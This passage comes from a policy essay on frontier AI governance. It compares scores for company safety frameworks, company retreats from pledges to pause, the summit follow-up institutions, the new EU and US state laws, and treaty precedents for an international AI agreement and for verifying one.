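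### Marks for quality

A company can keep its promise to publish a framework even if the framework is very weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a research non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups covering how a company finds risks, measures them, reduces them and decides who makes the decisions. A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent for exemplary treatment, and a definite commitment scored more than a phrase like "may consider". One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

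The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades, so low scores were likely. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have done much better without developing new practices.

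The frameworks were weakest on some of the things the companies had promised at Seoul. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many set thresholds using words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

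The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29 per cent on this scale, while the nine that published later average 16 per cent. The summit therefore did more to increase the number of frameworks than to improve their quality, although the later companies might have published nothing without it.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly, on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Its seven outside reviewers see evidence from public documents and a company survey, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The table compares the SaferAI scores with the institute's safety framework grades in the last two editions of its index, the earlier of which is the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

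| Company | SaferAI score | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

The two rankings agree on who ranks highest but disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for leaving itself discretion, and gave Meta credit for describing concrete ways its models could cause a catastrophe. Neither ranking comes from an entirely disinterested source. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out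 that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

Z.ai received the same grade as Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments and has no published framework either. The institute attributed both grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

### Disputed and withdrawn promises

Critics have accused several companies of breaking their commitments. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document that reports how a developer tested a model, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI published a model card about six weeks later. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds before publishing the final version in August.

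That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March but did not publish a model card until weeks later. The signatories also complained that Google had not made clear whether governments had tested the model. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had checked its models. The Seoul text does not settle the dispute, because it set a deadline for publishing a framework but none for reporting on each new model.

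Mistral responded to its failing grade by telling Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because the businesses that download the models choose their own safety controls. It also said there was a risk in a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. That may be a fair criticism of the index, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. Meta produced one even though it had published the weights of many models.

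The most serious retreat has been from promises to pause development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. It argued that this was a collective action problem, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI had already written in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause.

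The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model has no exception for what competitors do. A company that will stop only if its rivals stop has therefore withdrawn much of its promise, even if it remains a signatory. Companies are allowed to revise their approach and explain why, as Anthropic did, and its reason is plausible. But if that reason is right, companies could keep the promise only while doing so required little sacrifice.

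In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that their conditions were demanding. Companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on the same terms, and verifiably. The companies did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Voluntary frameworks that each company writes and can rewrite do not meet those conditions, and the companies have no power to inspect one another.

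### The White House pledges

The pledges Biden collected from companies in 2023 make a useful comparison because they were broader and had no deadline. The Seoul text listed most of them as existing good practice, before its eight new promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined that July. It split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledges' wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

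The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13, though Apple had been a signatory for only five months. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. All six had signed in the first round.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Weight security matters because anyone who stole the weights of a dangerous model could run it without its maker's safeguards. A zero may reflect poor security, but a company may also have good reasons not to publish how it guards its most valuable files. Some of the eleven also build few models of their own.

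Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the pledges, since the White House had not arranged for anyone to monitor them or inform the public. Many were also too vague to check, and a company could score well by supporting AI education and research on climate change, which it might have done anyway. The Seoul commitments were easier to check, because a missing framework is obvious.

### What the documents cannot prove

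All these scores measure what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with good internal practices and a thin framework would score badly, while one that ignored its own excellent framework would score well, and that only independent audits could tell them apart. The Future of Life Institute also has to assume that company statements are true. Anthropic told the institute that it had put most of its framework into practice, and the index lists Meta as having done the same. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still putting theirs into practice in June 2026.

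There is some evidence that a framework can change what a company does. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the thresholds in its policy, so it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights and against users who try to get round the safeguards. The policy worked as intended, but Anthropic had first published it in September 2023, before the first summit.

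The summits could have influenced the policy even at that date, because Sunak had announced the Bletchley meeting three months earlier. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the meeting opened, and several did so in October. Anthropic and METR also had their own reasons to write such a policy.

Nobody can know what the companies would have done without the Seoul commitments. All twelve companies on METR's list signed them, while DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published a framework. This pattern may not be an effect of signing, because companies that already intended to write a framework were probably more likely to sign. The timing is better evidence that the commitments had an effect. Nine companies published within ten months of Seoul, several of them in the weeks before the Paris summit, and none was added to the list in the rest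 of 2025. EU officials had also begun drafting rules for the same companies in late 2024, so some may have been preparing for regulation, but the Seoul deadline better explains the rush in February because the EU rules did not apply until August.

### Institutes, a network and a scientific report

Governments also followed up the summits by setting up their own institutions. The British AI Safety Institute was the first, and it would probably have existed in some form without Bletchley. The government had set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, before Sunak announced the summit, and he turned it into a permanent institute a week before the delegates arrived. The American institute was also only partly a product of the summit. Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department's standards agency to write guidelines for testing AI, and the agency then housed the institute, but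 Harris chose to present the institute in London during the week of the summit.

The international network of institutes is more clearly a product of the summits. The leaders at Seoul agreed, in an annex to their declaration, to cooperate on safety science. Six months later, ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched the network in San Francisco. Without Seoul, the institutes might have worked together only in pairs, as Britain and the United States had agreed to do in April 2024.

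The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and published their findings. The tests fulfilled part of what ten countries and the EU had agreed with companies at Bletchley. But the companies decided which models to hand over and for how long, and neither institute could have stopped a release.

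The British and American institutes and the international network have all since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute first, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The British institute's work also partly changed, since ministers said it would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. But it kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which had been Bletchley's main concerns. The new names are therefore weaker evidence for the dilution claim than they seem, though they do show that governments no longer found the word "safety" helpful.

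The International AI Safety Report is the result most directly due to the summits. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and about thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise him. An interim version appeared before Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025 before Paris, and a second in February 2026 before New Delhi. The experts summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm, but do not recommend policies. The report's influence is hard to find in the Paris and New Delhi declarations, although the negotiators of each had a new edition to draw on. It is still an answer to one part of the complaint, because a treaty on frontier AI would need an agreed account of the risks.

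### From promises to law

Voluntary promises can also give legislators something to copy. The EU, California and New York now require large AI developers to have safety frameworks. The table compares these laws with what companies promised in Seoul.

| Duty | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and give it to the EU's AI Office | Yes, publish and follow it | Yes, publish and follow it |
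| Set thresholds for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop if the risk stays too high | Yes | Yes, in the code | No | No |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | No specific duty | Yes, within two days in the gravest cases | Yes, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

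The Seoul commitments are easiest to recognise in the EU, where the code of practice of July 2025 includes a "Safety and Security Framework" that closely resembles the Seoul one, as Velasco and colleagues had expected of the drafts. The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models did not come from Seoul, because European negotiators settled them in December 2023, five months before the summit. But the Act does not say how a company should organise the work of meeting those duties, and the code fills that gap.

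The code is also stricter. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company must sort systemic risks into tiers based on measurable abilities, and that at least one tier must describe abilities no current model has. The company must estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. This requirement brings the Seoul promise to stop into the EU's rules.

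Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. By signing, Mistral accepted the duty it failed to carry out after Seoul. It may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen, since the code does not generally require companies to publish the whole document.

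The American laws originated before the Seoul summit. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, the Californian senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law a year later and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in Biden's executive order. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which the Seoul text does not. It also requires safety frameworks, which the Seoul text had called for. The largest companies had already written theirs by then, which made the requirement harder to oppose.

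Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes loosened their voluntary commitments without clear justification. California's SB 53 fixes this weakness by requiring a company that substantially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Yet the law lets each company write its own thresholds and does not require it to stop if it crosses them. A fine of $1 million is also small for companies with revenues in the billions, and the law does not make clear what would count as breaking a framework.

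The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's office then negotiated a final text that is close to California's law and has no such ban. American legislators thus left out the promise that companies have been quickest to abandon, which is to withhold models that are too dangerous. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

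These laws can require less than the voluntary policies they resemble. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, but Stelling and colleagues scored its voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Outsiders can rely on a legal minimum because a company cannot withdraw it on its own, but a company that does only what the law requires may do less than it once promised.

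The Seoul commitments therefore did lead to binding law, most directly in Europe, which weakens the complaint that summit promises had no effect. But each law binds companies rather than states, and a government can repeal its own law without the consent of other governments. China has adopted no equivalent, although Zhang and colleagues recommend that its regulators make frameworks compulsory. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The state laws still stand for now, because overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

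## What earlier treaties and legal theory suggest

A legislature can turn company promises into law much more easily than states can bind one another. Lawyers and political scientists have long argued over whether soft law between governments leads to treaties or replaces them. Critics and defenders of the AI summits each assume an answer.

### Why governments choose soft law

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Lipson called "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole" in world politics because treaties are so hard to enforce. He thought treaties work through reputation. A government that signs one makes its promise publicly and solemnly, so it loses more credibility if it breaks the promise. Governments stake less credibility on informal agreements, and their partners trust those agreements less.

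Governments often accept that loss of trust because they want to avoid a visible pledge, skip ratification, keep the terms easy to change, or act fast. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis with letters and a secret oral promise about American missiles in Turkey. Oil exporters set their quotas informally so they can adjust them when the market changes. But the superpowers put most of their limits on nuclear weapons into treaties. Those weapons took years to build and were visible to satellites, and the limits covered only known types for a fixed period.

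Frontier AI changes quickly, more like the oil market than a missile force, since companies release new models every few months. By Lipson's reasoning, governments would begin with informal agreements, as they did, and would save treaties for things that change slowly and that outsiders can count, such as data centres. He also noted that treaties are weakest when the parties need them most, because the benefits of a good reputation come over many years and a government that expects a war or a crisis cares less about them. A president who believed that the next two years of AI would decide who led the world for decades might break a treaty almost as readily as a declaration.

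In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated the hardness of law as a matter of degree. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises the three dimensions they used: obligation (whether an agreement is legally binding), precision, and delegation (whether an outside body can interpret or enforce it). The Council of Europe's AI convention is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, while the Seoul plan on risk thresholds was fairly precise but not binding. Governments in 2023 therefore had several options between a declaration alone and a treaty with an inspectorate.

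Abbott and Snidal expected states to choose hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful. They expected soft law when the facts were uncertain, there were many parties, ratification was difficult, or some states would gain more than others. Frontier AI fits all of these conditions, so the theory can explain a treaty as easily as a declaration. Much depends on how seriously governments take the danger. They have reason to accept inspections if they think a catastrophe is likely, but will want to wait and learn more if they think it is merely possible. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "potential" for catastrophic harm, which suggests that they thought it merely possible.

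Shaffer, a lawyer, and Pollack, a political scientist, thought earlier writers had missed that governments can use soft law and hard law to undermine each other, as well as using soft law to replace hard law or prepare for it. They expected this where powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden of a rule. Each state then takes the subject to the forum that suits it and promotes new texts there to weaken the existing ones. Their main example was the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food, in which the Americans relied on binding trade rules and the Europeans promoted a separate treaty on biosafety. Voluntary texts can also lose the flexibility that made them useful. When a trade court might rely on a food standard, for example, delegates bargain over it as hard as they would over a treaty.

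In 2023 and 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU broadly agreed on the need to test frontier models, and their texts built on one another. Since then the United States has organised one group of countries around supply chains and China another around access, while the EU enforces its own law. Shaffer and Pollack would expect these conditions to produce more texts and less progress towards a common rule. This fairly describes 2026, though China's organisation and the American group do not yet contradict each other on safety, because neither has said much about it.

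None of these writers describes quite what the displacement claim requires. Shaffer and Pollack discuss governments that use soft law against existing rules, but no international rule on frontier AI existed for the Bletchley Declaration to weaken. Abbott and Snidal accept that governments may stop at soft law because they prefer it. If so, that preference explains the missing treaty, and the declaration is only a sign of the preference. A critic of the declarations would have to show from the record that an easy declaration changes what governments want, because the theory does not establish this.

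### How long earlier treaties took

Abbott and Snidal identified three routes to binding rules. States can agree a framework convention and add detail later, start with a small group and admit more members, or begin with soft law and make it binding later. Governments took the framework route on ozone and climate, and the soft-law route on human rights. The summits' defenders hope that AI rules will develop as human rights law did, while a critic might wish that governments had started with a framework. The table compares the dates, and its last two columns show the number of calendar years from the starting point.

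| Subject | Starting point | Start of treaty talks | Binding text | In force | Years to text | Years to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, general duties | 1977, UN plan of action | 1981 | 1985, Vienna Convention | 1988 | 8 | 11 |
| Ozone, limits on chemicals | 1977, the same plan | 1986 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 10 | 12 |
| Climate | 1988, General Assembly resolution | 1990 mandate | 1992, framework convention | 1994 | 4 | 6 |
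| Nuclear non-proliferation | 1961, General Assembly resolution | 1965 | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 7 | 9 |
| Human rights | 1948, Universal Declaration | 1948 | 1966, two covenants | 1976 | 18 | 28 |
| State conduct in cyberspace | 2004, first UN expert group | None | None | None | 22 so far | 22 so far |
| Frontier AI | 2023, Bletchley Declaration | None | None | None | 3 so far | 3 so far |

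By this measure frontier AI is not late, since governments had no binding text on any of the other subjects after three years. It compares less well on the start of treaty talks. The General Assembly ordered climate negotiations two years after its first resolution on the subject. Talks on ozone and nuclear weapons began after four years, and the Assembly asked for a draft human rights covenant on the day it adopted the declaration. Three years after Bletchley, governments have not ordered talks on frontier AI. If they order none in 2027, only the cyber talks will have been slower to reach this stage.

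Treaty talks that start early can still take a long time. Western and communist governments disagreed over whether economic rights belonged in the same human rights covenant as civil ones, and in 1952 the UN General Assembly split the covenant in two. Governments took another fourteen years to finish the texts, and ten more to collect the 35 ratifications each needed to take effect.

Governments that moved faster usually promised less. The climate negotiations took only about fifteen months, partly because the United States refused binding limits on emissions and the other governments gave way. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The nuclear negotiations took over three years, according to figures in Lipson's article, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006). The United States and the Soviet Union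 could agree during the Cold War because the treaty required little of them. They kept their own weapons, promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and asked nearly every other country to give up the option of building nuclear weapons.

On that precedent, the easiest AI treaty for the United States and China to accept would be one that kept frontier models out of other countries' hands. Developing countries suspect rich ones of wanting such a treaty. The campaigners of 2023 asked for limits on the two leading countries themselves, which would be much harder for them to accept.

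Some of these treaties started without major powers. France and China, both nuclear powers, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and China and India joined the ozone agreements only after richer countries had promised them money. But in each case the biggest producers took part from the start. This history gives some support to Chatham House's view that a global AI agreement is a "non-starter" without Washington and Beijing.

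The cyber talks probably cover the subject closest to frontier AI, because states hide their cyber abilities, use them for spying and improve them quickly. UN experts agreed eleven voluntary norms in 2015, including a promise not to attack critical infrastructure. According to The Indian Express, the next round of experts deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and the permanent forum that followed is also non-binding. The UN adopted a binding convention on cybercrime in 2024, but it restrains criminals, and governments have been less willing to restrain their own agencies.

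### Why ozone moved fast

People who think an AI treaty was possible in 2023 often cite the ozone treaties. Progress on ozone was slow for the first eight years, which ended in the Vienna Convention, a treaty that mainly committed states to do research and exchange information. Thirty months later, after only about nine months of formal talks, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

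British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments had signed the convention. The discovery alarmed the public, although researchers had not yet proved the hole's cause when negotiators met in Montreal. The economics helped at least as much as the public alarm. A few companies made the chemicals, known as CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. It expected American regulation, wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules, and could hope to sell the substitutes. American officials estimated that the cuts would repay their cost many times over even if the United States acted alone.

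The Montreal negotiators also designed the protocol well. Members agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. The parties could later tighten the cuts on chemicals already listed without asking every parliament to ratify again, and they used this power as the science improved.

| Condition | Ozone in 1987 | Frontier AI |
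|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes |
| Visible harm | Yes, though its cause was unproven | Break-ins by AI agents in 2026; catastrophic harm still disputed |
| Substitutes | On the way | None with the same abilities |
| Worth acting alone | Yes, on American estimates | Doubtful, since rivals could pull ahead |
| Easy to measure | Yes, from production and trade figures | Partly, through chips and electricity |
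| Pressure on outsiders | A ban on trade in CFCs | Control of advanced chips |

AI shares with CFCs the conditions that make a treaty easier to enforce. Belfield expected that regulators would have to watch only five to ten companies, and governments that control the supply of chips could cut off a country that refused to join. But most of the conditions that made governments want the ozone treaty are missing for AI. A lead in CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and a country that gave them up first did not fall behind. The companies that would have to accept limits on AI are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it in the belief that it has no substitute.

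The ozone case is better support for a modest treaty. The Vienna Convention imposed few obligations, but it gave governments a forum when the evidence changed. If governments had agreed a similarly modest convention on frontier AI in 2024, they could have used it to negotiate limits after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But the climate convention was also a framework treaty, and its first binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005, covered only richer countries, and never bound the United States.

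### Whether treaties work

International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, according to a 2022 review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues. They gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, and consistently achieved their aims. These findings give reason to doubt that an AI treaty would have changed what states and companies did, as critics of the summits tend to assume.

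The paper's abstract also makes an exception for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Poirier and Hoffman suggested in a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that such mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective. This matters for AI because the texts governments have found easiest to sign have the weakest enforcement, and a framework convention modelled on the climate convention would have had no penalties.

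The review is a limited guide to AI. States had concluded more than 250,000 treaties by 2022, and researchers had measured the effects of few of them. Such studies often compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, which works badly for a treaty like the Montreal Protocol that every country eventually joined. Hoffman and colleagues also did not set out to compare treaties with declarations, so their result is not an argument for soft law. If binding treaties without enforcement usually fail, declarations that are neither binding nor enforced seem unlikely to do better.

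Other scholars have been more optimistic, because states keep most of their treaty promises. In the 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and thought persuasion and technical help worked better than sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance was high but proved little, because states comply with treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They called the size of the change a treaty requires its *depth*.

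They argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, and illustrated this with two countries that agree to lower their tariffs. Each does better if both keep the agreement than if neither does, but each is also tempted to cheat while the other complies. Suppose that a country gets C in each period when both comply, T when it alone cheats, and N when neither complies. If the other side punishes cheating by abandoning the agreement for n periods, the agreement holds when

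T − C ≤ (C − N)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. The right side is what the cheating country loses during the punishment, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much that country values the next period compared with this one. As the promised cuts grow, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, where both countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The numbers depend on their assumptions, but the pattern is not specific to tariffs.

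A limit on training frontier models would be a deep treaty. The payoff from cheating, T, could be enormous if a secret training run gave one country a lasting lead, and a government that thinks AI will settle everything within a few years puts little value on later periods. A successful cheater might even become too strong to punish, which the model does not allow for. But if an uncontrolled race would endanger everyone, the payoff without a treaty, N, is very low, and a large gap between N and the payoff from cooperation, C, makes a treaty easier to sustain. The strength of such a treaty therefore depends, again, on whether governments believe in the danger.

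A light convention on consultation and incident reports would have been much shallower. States would probably have complied with it, but by this argument their compliance would not have shown that it made anyone safer. The best case for such a convention is that states can strengthen a shallow treaty later, as they did with the ozone treaty.

### What inspectors would need to check

Any punishment depends on other states noticing the breach. The simplest rule to check would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power unless a regulator had approved them. Inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips were and whether a large group of them was being used for an undeclared run.

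Belfield proposed first giving every advanced chip a unique number and entering it in a registry. Auditors would follow each chip from factory to data centre and make random checks along the way. Operators of the largest data centres would send the auditors detailed, anonymous reports on their chip use. Auditors could also send a mathematical problem to a random chip. If the answer came back late, the chip might be busy with an undeclared run. This test would let auditors learn whether a chip was in use without seeing the model it was working on. Finally, inspectors would visit to look for tampering and compare what they found with the reports.

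Large training runs are hard to hide. Belfield cited an estimate that by 2030 one run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's and need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Satellite images can reveal a site of that size but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so someone would still have to inspect the site or its records. Developers may also learn to spread a run over many smaller sites, which Belfield admitted would weaken his plan. Since 2024, developers have also improved models partly by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a limit on training alone would not cover.

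In 2023 governments had few ways to verify compliance with an AI agreement. The reports on large training runs that Biden's order required went only to the American government, and auditing chips with mathematical problems was a new research proposal. Belfield was still describing the registry as a future step in September 2024. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six largely separate ways to verify an agreement, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually check compliance with these methods but warned that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested. Researchers therefore had a much better plan for verification than at the time of Bletchley, but not much more equipment to carry it out.

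This counts against a cap on training in 2023, but it does not rule out every treaty. States have agreed to inspections before settling how they would work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, and governments negotiated the standard inspection agreement over the following year. However, the IAEA already had inspectors, and its early rules had a serious gap. Inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere until its defeat in 1991. Governments agreed on stronger powers for inspectors in 1997.

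Foreign inspection of private companies has a precedent too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments must admit international inspectors to commercial chemical plants, with safeguards for trade secrets. The US Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. But negotiators had worked on it for more than a decade, and most armies had come to think chemical weapons were of little use.

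### How much the comparisons can prove

Writers on AI tend to choose the precedent that suits their argument. OpenAI's founders chose nuclear inspections, and the campaigners chose arms control treaties. The Indian Express columnist chose the cyber norms and concluded that rivals must negotiate together and that ten years of consensus talks is too slow for AI. He may be right on both points, but someone who started with the ozone treaties would have been more optimistic about speed.

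The table's seven rows are too few for statistics, and the selection leans towards success. People remember the Universal Declaration partly because the covenants followed. At the 1992 Rio summit, governments opened the climate convention for signature but couldn't agree on a forest treaty. They instead issued principles on forests with "non-legally binding" in the title. In 2007 they adopted another non-binding text on forests. If the table included forests, its record for soft law would look worse.

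The starting dates are also debatable. Ireland first raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and counting from then would add three years to the nuclear row. Counting from 2019, when governments endorsed the OECD's principles on AI, AI has gone seven years without a treaty on its most powerful systems, which is as long as the nuclear powers took to write theirs.
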